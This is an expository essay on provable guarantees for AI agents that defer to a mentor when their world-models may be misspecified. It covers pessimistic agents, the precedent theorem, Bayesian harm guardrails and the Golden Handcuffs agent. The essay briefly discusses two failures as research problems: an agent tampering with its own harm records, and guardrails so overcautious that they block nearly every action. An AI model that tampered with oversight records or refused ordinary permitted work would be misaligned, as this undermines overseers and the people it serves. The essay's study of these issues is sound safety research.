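# Deference guarantees that do not require agents to detect their own misspecification

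## Deferring agents and errors they cannot see

A deferring agent is a learning system that can hand a decision to a trusted person or program. This trusted party is called the *mentor* here, though papers also call it an advisor, an expert or a demonstrator. Researchers in AI safety study deferring agents because some mistakes are permanent. A self-driving car, for example, cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. Over the past several years, researchers have proved that certain deferring agents do little harm, come close to the mentor's performance and ask for help more and more rarely. Most of these proofs assume that the agent's list of possible worlds includes the real one. If this assumption is false, the agent may be unable to detect the error, so some researchers look for guarantees that hold whether or not it does.

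### A boiler, a caretaker and a list of possible buildings

Suppose a program runs the heating in an old block of flats. Every hour it reads the indoor and outdoor temperatures, sets the boiler, and receives a reward between 0 and 1 for how comfortable the flats are. It can also *defer* by ringing the caretaker, who has looked after the building for thirty years, and following their advice.

The program's *policy* is a rule that takes any history of readings and settings and gives an action, or a probability for each action. A *world-model* is a hypothesis about the building that gives probabilities for the next readings and reward, given the history and the next boiler setting. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines both this way and lets both depend on the whole history, which allows for a building that changes as it ages.

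The *hypothesis class* is the set of all world-models the program can consider. Suppose there are three, in which the flats lose about one, two or three degrees an hour with the boiler off. The program starts by giving each a probability of one third. One night the thermometer shows a loss of two degrees in an hour, which had a probability of 0.1 under the first world-model, 0.6 under the second and 0.3 under the third. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the matching figure and rescales the results to sum to one. The updated probabilities, called the *posterior*, are again 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. A second such reading changes the posterior to about 0.02, 0.78 and 0.20.

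*Realizability* is the assumption that the true environment μ is in the class M, which Cohen and Hutter write as μ ∈ M. *Misspecification* means that this assumption is false. For example, the class is misspecified if the windows leak, so that heat loss depends on the wind, but none of the three world-models includes wind. More data will not fix this, because a world-model outside the class in effect starts with probability zero, and zero times anything is zero. The posterior will usually still settle on the least bad member of the class, with confidence that looks the same as confidence in the truth.

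*Embedded World-Models*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats this as the normal condition of an agent in the real world. The obvious remedy is a bigger class of world-models. Cohen and Hutter point out that realizability becomes an innocuous assumption if the class includes, roughly, every world-model that a computer program can approximate, but nobody can compute the posterior over that class. Any controller that someone could install works with a far smaller class, and a program that is part of the world it models cannot hold a complete copy of that world.

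*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) bounds how far an agent falls short of its best mentor. The bound contains the term ln(1/w), where w is the probability the agent initially gives to the true environment. This term is about 7 when w is one in a thousand and about 14 when w is one in a million, so a very low initial probability weakens the bound only modestly. But the guarantee depends on the assumption that w is above zero, because at w = 0 the term is infinite and the bound no longer limits the shortfall.

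### The two-action trap

The first hard frost since the program was installed raises the pressure in the pipes, and the program must open one of two unlabelled valves. In building A, the left valve relieves the pressure and the right valve empties the boiler, which cracks beyond repair and leaves the flats permanently cold. In building B, the valves are the other way round. Nobody has touched either valve before, and the two buildings have behaved identically on every earlier night.

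Marcus Hutter described the simplest form of this problem in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), where a single first choice leads to heaven or to hell. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues also call it "Heaven or Hell" in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). No algorithm does well in both worlds. To prove this, let T be the number of hours remaining and p the probability that the program opens the left valve. The reward is 1 in every hour after the right choice and 0 in every hour after the wrong one.

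- In building A the program expects a total reward of pT, and the best policy earns T, so the expected loss is (1 − p)T.
- In building B the program expects (1 − p)T, and the expected loss is pT.

The two losses add up to T whatever p is, so at least one is T/2 or more. The program can calculate p from the past in any way, but p will be the same in both buildings because no observation can distinguish A from B until after the valve is open.

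An agent's *regret* is the reward it loses relative to a reference policy. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, presents the same pair of worlds, identical except that two actions swap places, and concludes that every algorithm has linear regret in at least one of them, meaning that the loss grows in proportion to the number of steps. The state with the cracked boiler is a *trap*, a state from which the agent can never regain the lost long-run reward.

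This argument does not depend on misspecification, because a program whose class consists of exactly A and B satisfies realizability in either building and still fails. The program needs something beyond realizability, and Plaut and colleagues group the options into three kinds: an assumption that every error is recoverable, prior knowledge of what is dangerous, or external help. The caretaker is external help, and one telephone call solves the problem if the caretaker knows the valves.

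Access to a mentor is not enough by itself, because the agent also has to ask for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that in general any algorithm whose share of steps spent asking falls to zero can do arbitrarily badly in the worst case, even with a mentor who avoids catastrophe with certainty. The outcome therefore depends heavily on when the agent asks, and many agents decide this by consulting their own hypotheses.

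When the program's class contains both A and B, the ratio of their posterior probabilities is still what it was on the first day, because both world-models gave the same probability to everything that has happened. If the odds were even, half the posterior predicts ruin from the left valve and half predicts ruin from the right, so the program has a strong reason to ring the caretaker. If B is not in the class, every remaining hypothesis favours the left valve and the program has no reason to ring. The boiler is then lost if the building is in fact B.

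### Why checking the past does not settle it

Testing its hypothesis class before relying on it would not help the program find this error. A test here is any computation that takes the record of past nights and either raises an alarm or does not. The class contains A and lacks B, so an alarm would be false in building A and correct in building B. But the record has the same probability distribution in both buildings, so the test is equally likely to raise an alarm in either. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate therefore detects this misspecification 1% of the time, however many mild nights the record covers.

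Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, analyses a closely related case. A hidden fair coin J has been tossed once. All the training data come from a region where the labels are coin flips unrelated to J, while the question concerns a second region, where the label equals J. No amount of data from the training region reduces the one bit of uncertainty about the answer, but one observation from the second region removes it. Both values of J are in the hypothesis class here, so the example concerns uncertainty rather than misspecification, but the obstacle is the same. Young also shows, for a version with noisy labels where a small fraction η of the data comes from the second region, that a dataset of n points provides almost no information about J unless η is at least of the order of 1/n. If hard frost comes on one night in a thousand, a record of fifty nights is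 almost useless for answering the question about the valves.

Other fields have met this limit too. *Unknown Unknowns* (Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues, 2026), a review of machine learning in physics, defines a model as misspecified when it cannot represent the true process, including its hidden variables and causal structure. The review concedes that observation can only test a weaker condition, whether the model reproduces the data so far. A model may therefore pass every available test of fit and still have the mechanism wrong. In statistics, David Freedman's *Diagnostics Cannot Have Much Power Against General Alternatives* (2012) argues that tests of a model have little power unless the alternatives are narrowly defined. For instance, no test of whether observations are independent can detect every form of dependence.

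Tests are still useful. *On the Impossibility of Specification Testing of Interference Models* (2026) studies models of experiments in which one person's treatment may affect another person's outcome. It proves that no test detects every departure from such a model, and recommends stating which departures matter and building tests for those. This approach suits the leaky windows, because anyone who suspects the wind can compare the program's errors on windy and calm nights. No such comparison is available for the valves, because the error there concerns an action that nobody has taken, and a deferring agent most needs protection from errors of this kind.

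### Disagreement, unfamiliarity and a missing truth

People may mean three different things when they speak of an agent "knowing that it does not know". The agent may notice *disagreement* among the hypotheses that still have appreciable posterior probability. It may notice that a situation is unlike earlier ones, which is *novelty detection*. Or it may notice that its hypothesis class lacks the truth, which is *self-diagnosis*.

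Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, make roughly these distinctions within machine learning. They separate estimation uncertainty (how much the fitted model would vary with other data or another training run), distributional uncertainty (a shift between training and use) and model uncertainty (a truth outside the model class, or systematic bias from training). They object that standard methods leave out model uncertainty, and must, because the true distribution is not available to compare predictions against. Hüllermeier and Waegeman had already noted in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) that the usual treatment assumes a correct hypothesis space, so that model uncertainty "is simply ignored". They suggest that including it would require expressing uncertainty over several candidate hypothesis spaces. That may well help, but the union of the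 candidates is itself a hypothesis class, and the truth can lie outside it too.

Disagreement can disappear even though the danger remains, as happened when building B dropped out of the class. Young proves a version of this for ensembles, which are groups of separately trained networks. Engineers use the spread among the networks as a measure of uncertainty, but under one common kind of training the spread shrinks to zero while the real uncertainty stays at a fixed positive value.

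A classifier's confidence in one of its known answers also does not mean that an input is familiar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier that has learned only to separate cats from dogs may label an airplane with full confidence if the airplane shares whatever feature separates them. Measuring how far an input lies from earlier ones can also fail, because the distance depends on features the network learned for another purpose. When Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, a standard distance-based detector scored 0.537 at telling dogs from those familiar classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

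Unfamiliarity is also poor evidence of misspecification. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues give the example of gravitational waves from merging black holes, which are rare but turn up about as often as theory predicts, so they count in the model's favor. A model can also be misspecified in familiar conditions, as when the leaky windows distort the program's predictions on ordinary nights.

This separation mostly helps a deferring agent. Suppose the program has a standing instruction to call the caretaker whenever the outdoor temperature falls below the lowest on record. On the night of the frost in building B, that instruction saves the boiler, even though the class still lacks B and the program has diagnosed nothing. But the instruction assumes that danger shows up in the thermometer reading. If limescale raises the pressure on a mild evening, the instruction gives the program no additional reason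 to call.

### What counts as a guarantee

In this literature, a guarantee is a proved bound on harm, regret, or the number of questions the agent asks the mentor. A bound on harm limits the probability of some bad event. For instance, Cohen and Hutter show that, under realizability, with probability at least 1 − δ their agent never causes the first event of a given kind. Regret is measured against a reference policy. Plaut and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, use the mentor's policy, whereas Kosoy uses the best possible policy. Kosoy notes that where every action is safe, a mentor who acts at random does no harm, but an agent that always defers to this mentor earns much less reward than it could.

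How much a fatal error counts also depends on the standard of comparison. Hutter considered a more lenient standard that compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's current state. Choosing the wrong valve then counts as one bad decision instead of T hours of lost reward, which Hutter thought fairer to an agent that had too little information to choose well. This standard may be fairer, but it doesn't protect the tenants. Plaut and colleagues observe that an agent in Hell meets it easily, because all actions there are equally bad.

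The other bounds are useful only alongside a bound on questions, because a program that calls the caretaker every hour is as safe as the caretaker but saves the caretaker no work. Kosoy's theorem limits both total regret and the number of questions. With an effective *horizon* of N steps (the span over which future reward still counts appreciably), total regret grows no faster than N to the power 3/4, and the number of questions grows roughly as N to the power 1/4. For N = 10,000, those factors are 1,000 and 10, before multiplying by constants that depend on the problem. The theorem requires a finite list of hypotheses that includes the true one.

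The value of a deference guarantee that does not require agents to detect their own misspecification depends on what its proof assumes in place of realizability and what the agent can no longer do. Substitutes for realizability include pessimism over the hypotheses that fit the data, hypotheses that describe only part of the world, models of the mentor, similarity between situations, calibration, recoverable mistakes, bounded horizons and mentors who can cope with new situations. The loss of capability is easy to overlook in discussions of safety. For example, a heating program that never opens a valve unless the caretaker has opened it first may keep the boiler intact for decades, but for the same reason it may never find the setting that would halve the fuel bill.

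## Pessimism over the hypotheses that fit the data

The most cautious way to use a hypothesis class is to act only when the action is acceptable under every hypothesis that fits the data, and to defer otherwise. Cohen and Hutter's agent relaxes this rule by ignoring the least probable hypotheses, which lets it handle noisy readings and plan far ahead. Their safety proof assumes realizability, but it also depends heavily on an unusual property of the hypothesis class.

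### Acting only when every hypothesis agrees

Suppose the heating system has a bypass that must be open on cold nights, and the program has to learn from the caretaker at what temperature to open it. Its hypothesis class contains one rule for every threshold, which is to open the bypass at or below that temperature and shut it above. So far the caretaker has shut it at −3 °C and opened it at −8 °C, so every threshold that fits lies between those two temperatures. All the remaining rules open the bypass at −12 °C and shut it at 2 °C. They differ at −5 °C, so the program calls the caretaker, whose answer narrows the range of thresholds that fit.

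If the nights are independent draws from one climate, the calls soon become rare. After n nights, the next one falls in the gap only if its temperature is the closest of all n + 1 to the true threshold, from above or from below. The chance of this is at most 2/(n + 1), so the expected number of calls in the first 1,000 nights is at most about 15. The program never sets the bypass wrongly, provided one of the thresholds is correct.

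Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, call a learner *reliable* if it answers "yes" only when the answer is yes and "no" only when it is no. It may also answer "I don't know". Since a learner that always answers "I don't know" is reliable, they also require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it gives this answer on at most a fraction ε of cases. Their method keeps a list of every formula that fits the examples and answers "yes" or "no" only when the whole list agrees. The proof of reliability assumes only realizability, which here means that the true formula is on the list, so any unanimous answer must be correct.

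*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) extended the idea to inputs that an adversary may choose. With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction must be within ε of the truth, and the number of "I don't know" answers must be limited. For a finite class without noise, the limit is one less than the number of hypotheses, because the learner answers "I don't know" only when the remaining hypotheses disagree, and the observed outcome then eliminates at least one of them. In the paper's example, one patron of a bar starts fights and another prevents them, and the owner must predict whether there will be a fight each evening. Ten patrons give 90 possible pairs, so the owner answers "I don't know" at most 89 times, although there are 1,024 possible groups of drinkers.

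Now suppose that the bypass freezes if anyone opens it below −15 °C. No single threshold captures this. On a night of −18 °C every remaining rule recommends opening, so the program opens the bypass without ringing. Li, Littman and Walsh's definition allows this failure. It requires the limit on questions to hold even when the truth is outside the class, but it doesn't require accuracy in that case, so a misspecified learner must stop asking within the limit and may then be wrong indefinitely.

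They point out that if the data eliminate every hypothesis, the learner can conclude that the truth was missing. But for yes-or-no questions, their algorithm can never eliminate every hypothesis, because the learner receives the correct answer only when its hypotheses disagree, and then at least one of them must have predicted that answer.

A richer class would have saved the bypass. If the class had also contained rules with a second, lower threshold, the surviving rules would have given different answers for any night colder than the coldest so far, and the program would have rung. But richer classes can require far more questions. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) describes a worst case in which a learner that must be certain has to see 2ⁿ − 1 examples, over a million for n = 20. The Alignment Forum post *reliable prediction* notes that learnability in this sense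 is hard to prove for anything beyond a small finite set of experts or a class of linear predictors.

Even thresholds become difficult if an adversary picks the temperatures, because every new night can fall inside the remaining gap. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a milder setting in which most cases are independent draws, an adversary inserts the rest, and abstaining on an inserted case is not penalized. It shows that a learner that knows the distribution of ordinary cases can keep its total of errors and needless abstentions to the order of log T over T rounds. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proves that without that knowledge the total must be of order √T, even for one very simple kind of class. For T = 10,000, √T is 100 while ln T is about 9. Both papers assume that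 the true labelling rule is in the class.

*Reliable Agnostic Learning* drops the assumption about the rule, but its algorithms are for "natural distributions" of examples. They suit spam filtering better than the frozen bypass, where the danger is an input unlike the earlier ones.

When the data are noisy, a single wrong prediction no longer eliminates a hypothesis. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) handles noise when learning thresholds by collecting a batch of examples and discarding the thresholds that make clearly more errors than the best one. A learner can instead weight the hypotheses. The learner in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) starts with equal probabilities on a finite list of models, predicts with their posterior average when its estimate of the remaining error is small,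 and otherwise answers "I don't know".

### The worst case over most of the posterior

Cohen and Hutter's agent also weights its hypotheses, but it chooses actions as well as predictions. Cohen and Hutter judge a policy by its *value*, the expected sum of future rewards, where each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before. They rescale this sum to lie between 0 and 1.

The designer picks a number β between 0 and 1. At every step the agent ranks its world-models by posterior probability and takes them from the top until their total exceeds β. It then finds the policy whose lowest value within this set is as high as possible:

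π_β = argmax over policies π of [ min over world-models ν in the set of V(π, ν) ]

After one cold night, the three world-models of the block of flats had posterior probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The values below are invented for illustration.

| Policy | Loses 1° an hour (0.1) | Loses 2° (0.6) | Loses 3° (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler off overnight | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Boiler low overnight | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

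An agent that maximized expected reward would switch the boiler off, which has an average value of 0.66. With β = 0.8, the pessimistic agent considers the two-degree and three-degree models, which have a combined posterior probability of 0.9. The worst-case value is 0.3 with the boiler off and 0.6 with it low, so the agent keeps it low. With β = 0.5, it would consider only the two-degree model and switch the boiler off.

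An agent like this has little reason to explore, so Cohen and Hutter added a mentor. The agent also has a class of *mentor-models*, each a policy the mentor might be following, and updates their probabilities whenever the mentor acts. To decide whether to defer, it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random from the two posteriors and calculates X, the value of that policy in that world. It compares X with Y, its own best worst-case value, and defers if X exceeds Y + Z, where Z is a fresh positive random number. If X is 0.9, Y is 0.6 and Z is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent defers with probability 0.15. The agent defers more often when the mentor might earn more reward.

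The agent also defers whenever Y = 0, which is the most important condition for safety. Y = 0 means that each available policy leads to zero reward forever in at least one world-model in the set.

### Matching the mentor while asking less and less

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment is among the world-models and the mentor's true policy is among the mentor-models. They prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy is eventually no lower than that of the mentor's, to within any fixed positive margin, and the probability of deferring tends to zero.

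To see why, suppose that the mentor's policy kept looking better than the agent's by some fixed margin. The agent's probability of deferring would then stay above some positive number, so it would keep observing the results of the mentor's policy. Its top world-models would become accurate about the next k steps of that policy. Since the agent could copy those steps and chooses not to, the mentor's advantage must come after step k. This holds for every k, but discounting shrinks everything after step k by a factor of γᵏ, so for large enough k the advantage would be smaller than the fixed margin, which is a contradiction.

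Both results are asymptotic, so neither bounds the number of calls in the first year. Cohen and Hutter also assume that real rewards never fall below some small positive number, which ensures that the Y = 0 clause applies only finitely often. The comparison with the mentor starts from the agent's current situation, so an agent that has already cracked the boiler passes it easily. Proving safety therefore requires a separate theorem.

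### The precedent theorem

In this theorem, an *event* E is any set of pairs of a possible history and a next action. The event happens when the actual history and next action are one of these pairs. Examples are "somebody opens the left valve" and "somebody runs the boiler above 80 °C for a tenth consecutive hour". Nobody has to tell the agent which events matter.

Cohen and Hutter call the result the Probably Respecting Precedent Theorem. Let w(μ) be the initial probability of the true environment μ. For some constant c_E > 0, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

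1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)).

The mentor may still cause it. The proof has six steps.

1. Build a copy of the true environment, called μ_E. It behaves exactly like μ until E happens, and from then on every reward is zero.

2. Check that μ_E is in the class. Cohen and Hutter use the class of all world-models that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory, and assume that μ is in it. If testing for E is cheap enough, a program that runs μ and also tests for E stays within the limits. So μ_E has a positive initial probability, and c_E is the ratio w(μ_E)/w(μ).

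3. Until E happens, μ and μ_E give the same probability to everything the agent observes. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies both by the same factors, and the posterior probability of μ_E stays at exactly c_E times that of μ. No amount of data from before E can refute the copy.

4. The posterior probability of the truth rarely falls far. Suppose the truth and one rival each have probability 0.5, and the next reading is "warm" with probability 0.8 under the truth and 0.4 under the rival. The truth rises to 2/3 after a warm reading and falls to 1/4 after a cold one. Its reciprocal, which was 2, becomes 1.5 with probability 0.8 and 4 with probability 0.2, and the average of those is again 2. The reciprocal behaves like a gambler's wealth in a fair game, so by Doob's inequality the chance that it ever grows by a factor of k is at most 1/k. Hence the truth's posterior ever falls to w(μ)/k with probability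 at most 1/k.

5. If the posterior of μ_E exceeds 1 − β, the agent's set must contain μ_E, because all the other world-models together hold less than β. Any policy that causes E now has a worst-case value of zero. If another policy has a positive worst-case value, the agent follows a policy of that kind, which does not cause E. If none has, then Y = 0 and the mentor chooses.

6. So the agent can cause E first only if the posterior of μ_E has fallen to 1 − β or less, which means that the posterior of μ has fallen to (1 − β)/c_E or less. By step 4, the probability that this ever happens is at most (1 − β)/(c_E · w(μ)).

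Two corollaries follow. If a program can test with little computation whether the mentor would ever take an action, then as β approaches 1 the agent almost certainly never takes an action the mentor would never take. With the same high probability, causing an unprecedented event is never useful to the agent for getting more reward, because the agent's worst-case value after any such event is zero.

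### The price of the last step

Suppose w(μ) = 0.01 and c_E = 1/1024, which is the value of c_E if the test for E adds ten bits to the program and the prior halves a world-model's probability for every extra bit. The failure bound is then (1 − β) × 1024 × 100, and the designer must set 1 − β to about 10⁻⁷ to keep it at or below 1%. At that setting, the agent has to consider nearly every world-model to which it assigns a probability above one in ten million.

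Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for an initial period so that the truth's probability can rise. If it reaches 0.9, the requirement relaxes to about 9 × 10⁻⁶. But by step 3, experience before E cannot raise c_E. An event that takes 100 bits to describe has a c_E of about 10⁻³⁰, and with w(μ) = 0.01 the designer needs 1 − β to be about 10⁻³⁴. The program never measures limescale, so a danger that depends on limescale may have no short description in terms of temperatures and settings. The theorem formally covers such a danger, but with a constant so small that the guarantee has little practical use.

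Such an agent will also defer for reasons that look silly. For example, its class contains a world in which all reward ends at the thousandth hour whatever anyone does. If the posterior of that world is above 1 − β at that hour, then Y = 0 and the program must call the caretaker. The next positive reward rules out this world, but the class contains many others like it. Cohen and Hutter prove that such calls eventually stop, but don't say how many there will be. They also cite 2003 experiments in which Chris Gaskett found that extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

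Their informal case that the agent can be useful is in some tension with the calculation above. They ask how often people fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real, and answer "very often", which suggests that a 99% pessimistic agent could do better than a human mentor. That sounds right for 99%, but the calculation requires 99.99999%, and people probably overlook far fewer patterns that are that certain.

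A small example proves that the agent can surpass its mentor. The mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and the reward is 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails, so the mentor's value is 3/4. The agent must match this value at every late step, including when it chooses tails. With γ = 0.9, alternating between tails and heads, starting with tails, is worth only about 0.737, because the earlier, lower reward counts for more. The agent therefore has to choose heads more than half the time in the long run, however large β is. So a larger β does not turn the agent into a copy of its mentor, a possibility Cohen and Hutter had wondered about.

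The same example reveals a gap in the precedent theorem. Let E be the event that an outside observer, who has considered both a fair coin and one slightly biased toward heads, becomes 99% sure of the bias. If the mentor made every choice, E would have only a small probability. With the agent in charge, E is certain to happen eventually. But the theorem implies that, for β very close to 1, the agent will almost certainly not be the one to complete E, so the mentor must nearly always do it. The agent's choices bring the observer close to 99%, and an innocent coin flip by the mentor then crosses the threshold.

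Gradual harm may work the same way. If slight overheating wears out the boiler a little each night, the theorem limits who causes the final crack but not who caused the wear. The mentor, not the agent, would need to recognize how close the danger is.

### Where the proof needs the truth

The proof uses realizability twice. Step 2 copies μ, so μ must be in the class, and step 4 relies on w(μ) being positive. The proof also requires *closure*, meaning that for every event E of the relevant kind, the class must contain a copy of the true environment in which E ends all reward. Cohen and Hutter note that the theorem extends to any class that is closed in this way for all its world-models, and that limiting computing time is a natural way to build such a class.

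Under a stronger form of closure, the safety result does not require realizability. Suppose the class is a list of ordinary world-models, each paired with a copy in which E ends all reward, and every copy starts with 1/1024 of its original's probability. Until E happens, each copy makes the same predictions as its original. Data can therefore shift probability between pairs but not within a pair, so the copies together always hold 1/1025 of the posterior. If β is above 0.9991, the ordinary world-models together hold less than β, so the agent's set must contain at least one copy. Step 5 then works with that copy in place of μ_E, and the agent never causes E first.

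μ does not appear in this argument. The argument requires only that some world-model gives the observed readings a positive probability, so that the posterior exists. Its conclusion holds with certainty, and the argument needs a less extreme β than the original theorem, because the data no longer have to favour one particular world-model.

In the unlabelled valves example, the program's class contained building A but not building B, so every hypothesis favoured the left valve. Closure supplies a copy of A in which opening the left valve ends all reward. For this choice, the copy serves the same purpose as B, even though nobody thought of B. In another copy, opening the right valve ends all reward. The program has to open one of the two valves, so if both copies are in the set, every policy has a worst-case value of zero, and the program rings the caretaker.

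The designer must still choose in advance a family of events that includes the dangerous one and give it a large enough share of the prior. That share is limited, since ten bits can pick out only 1,024 events. But listing kinds of action that might be fatal looks much easier than specifying a complete and correct model of the building.

The performance results no longer hold if the true world-model is missing from the agent's hypotheses. The proofs that the agent matches its mentor and that it asks for help less and less both require its top world-models to converge on the truth. Without that convergence, the agent may settle for a poor policy or keep asking the mentor for help indefinitely.

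### Does a class of all computable worlds solve the problem?

Cohen and Hutter defend realizability by arguing that a large enough class makes the assumption innocuous. This seems fair as a claim about mathematics, because if the physical world follows computable laws, perhaps with some randomness, then some hypothesis in the class describes it.

Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates the agent's choice to within a chosen margin, but it requires an enormous amount of computation. To plan to within 0.01 with γ = 0.99, it must look 459 steps ahead and consider every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards. Even a toy heating system with two settings, five temperature readings and two reward levels has about 10⁵⁹⁷ such sequences. Before planning, the algorithm must also run enough world-models on the entire history to find out which belong in the set.

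A less obvious difficulty arises if the agent is part of the world it models. Suppose the program's computer is in the boiler room and warms the thermometer slightly when it works hard. Predicting the next reading exactly then requires knowing how hard the computer has been working, and in general the only way to find that out is to repeat its computation. But the computer runs a great many world-models to choose one action, so repeating its computation takes more resources than running any one of them. The true environment therefore exceeds the limits on time and memory that define the class. Raising those limits does not help, because the agent would then have more demanding world-models to run and its own computation would grow too.

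The bound depends on w(μ), the probability of the exact truth, and has no term for a world-model that is merely close. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't cover a world-model that treats the computer's heat as random noise, even though such a model may predict almost perfectly and be good enough for most purposes. So using the class of all computable worlds makes realizability a harmless assumption for an idealized agent outside its world, but not for a program that someone could install. The version based on paired copies works better for such a program, since a designer can pair even three crude models of a building with copies for a few hundred events.

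### A bound on the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use a similar pessimism in a guardrail, a check that can veto another system's proposed actions. Each hypothesis, which they call a theory, gives a probability that an action will cause harm. They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. The most worried member's estimate is always at least as high as the correct one, whereas a majority vote could overrule the member who is right.

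The first bound is for independent observations. It is calculated by multiplying each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts, then using the prediction of the theory with the largest product. With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior. The chosen theory's posterior is then no larger than the true theory's, but its product is at least as large, so it must predict at least as high a probability of harm. The theorem guarantees that some amount of data is enough but does not give the amount.

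The second bound allows each observation to depend on earlier ones, as it does when an agent's actions affect what it sees. It starts from step 4 of the precedent proof, which shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its initial probability. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's initial probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always kept. The highest probability of harm predicted by any kept theory is then at least the true probability of harm, for every action at every step.

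With an initial probability of 0.01 for the truth and δ = 0.01, α must be below 10⁻⁴. This is about a thousand times less demanding than the 10⁻⁷ calculated earlier for the precedent theorem, because the bound omits the factor c_E. The guardrail doesn't need that factor because the true theory itself predicts the harm, but this makes the bound depend more heavily on realizability. If the class contains building A but not building B, the left valve is safe according to every theory, including the most pessimistic. The class has no copies that would cast doubt on this, so the guardrail approves the action that destroys the boiler.

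Bengio and colleagues state their assumption that the truth has a positive initial probability, and show that without it the posterior may never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only theories with positive probability are that it favours heads and that it favours tails by the same amount. As the coin is tossed, their posterior odds follow a random walk, so each theory's probability comes arbitrarily close to 1 and then falls below the other's, infinitely often. They note that for independent data the posterior can settle on the theories closest to the truth, but those theories may still be wrong about the valve.

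One of their arguments resembles the use of copies. A theory that predicts when harm occurs and one that predicts when somebody *records* harm make identical predictions as long as the recording works, so the data cannot separate them. If α is small enough, the guardrail will very probably keep both. If tampering with the records also counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail has grounds to veto the first act of tampering, even though the data contain no examples of it.

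To test the bounds, Bengio and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with ten arms that explodes if a payout is too high. A hidden list of ten binary digits determines the average payouts, and the guardrail starts with equal probabilities on all 1,024 possible lists, so realizability holds by design. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 rounds for each setting. When α was near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and the player rarely died but earned little. When α was near 1, it rejected few actions and the player often died. For actions that were harmful half the time, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger when α was large. At intermediate values of α, it performed much like a simple average over the posterior.

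A guarantee with δ = 5% would require α below about 0.00005 in this game, where the guardrail blocks nearly everything. The player knows the structure of the game and has only ten digits to learn, so the overcaution does not come from misspecification or approximate computation. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might reduce it. They also hope to replace complete theories with partial explanations, a step toward hypotheses that leave some of the world undescribed. Cohen's later work with Ebtekar keeps the mentor and the imagined disaster but simplifies the rule for deciding when to defer.

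## Deferring when a disaster cannot be ruled out

In April 2026 Ebtekar and Cohen published Golden Handcuffs, a deferring agent that simplifies the pessimistic agent of Cohen and Hutter. It maximizes ordinary expected reward instead of searching for the worst hypothesis, and it is cautious because its prior allows for a punishment that never occurs in the real world. Its safety theorem does not depend on the probability of the true environment.

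### A punishment that never comes

Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, as before, but the agent's world-models may predict rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number that the designer chooses. At first the agent does not know whether negative rewards occur. After many comfortable nights it expects more of them, and from then on a change could gain it little but lose it a great deal.

Suppose L is 999 and the flats have been earning 0.9 an hour. For a familiar boiler setting, the agent puts the chance of a permanent reward of −L at one in 10,000. For a new setting that would otherwise earn 1 an hour, it puts the chance at one in 100. The familiar setting is worth about 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the new one about 0.99 − 9.99 = −9, so the agent keeps the familiar setting. If the worst imaginable reward had been 0, the new setting would have been worth 0.99 and the agent would have tried it.

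Ebtekar and Cohen point out that a designer can get the same effect without negative numbers by rescaling the real rewards to the top of the range that the world-models allow. For L = 999, the rescaled rewards lie between 0.999 and 1.

### Two reasons to call a mentor

The agent may have several mentors, each selected with a fixed probability. At each step t, it calculates V\*, the highest expected value any policy could have, averaged over all its world-models. It then proceeds as follows.

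1. If a mentor is partway through a turn, that mentor chooses the action.
2. Otherwise, if V\* is −1 or less, a mentor chooses the action for this step.
3. In either case under step 2, with probability t^(−1/3) the agent instead draws a mentor at random and hands over control for H(t) = ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps.
4. If no mentor has control, the agent takes the action with the highest expected value.

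The condition in step 2 is the *safety trigger*. If every future without a disaster gives the full reward of 1, V\* falls to −1 when the chance of a permanent −L reaches 2/(L + 1), which is one in 500 for L = 999. One dangerous option does not set off the trigger, because the agent can choose another. With the two unlabelled valves, both options are new, so for large enough L even the better one is worth less than −1 and the program rings the caretaker.

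The random turns let the agent find out whether a mentor knows a better strategy. They grow longer because a good strategy may take a while to show results. With γ = 0.99, a turn that starts at the millionth step lasts about 230 steps, and everything after those steps counts for only a tenth of the value.

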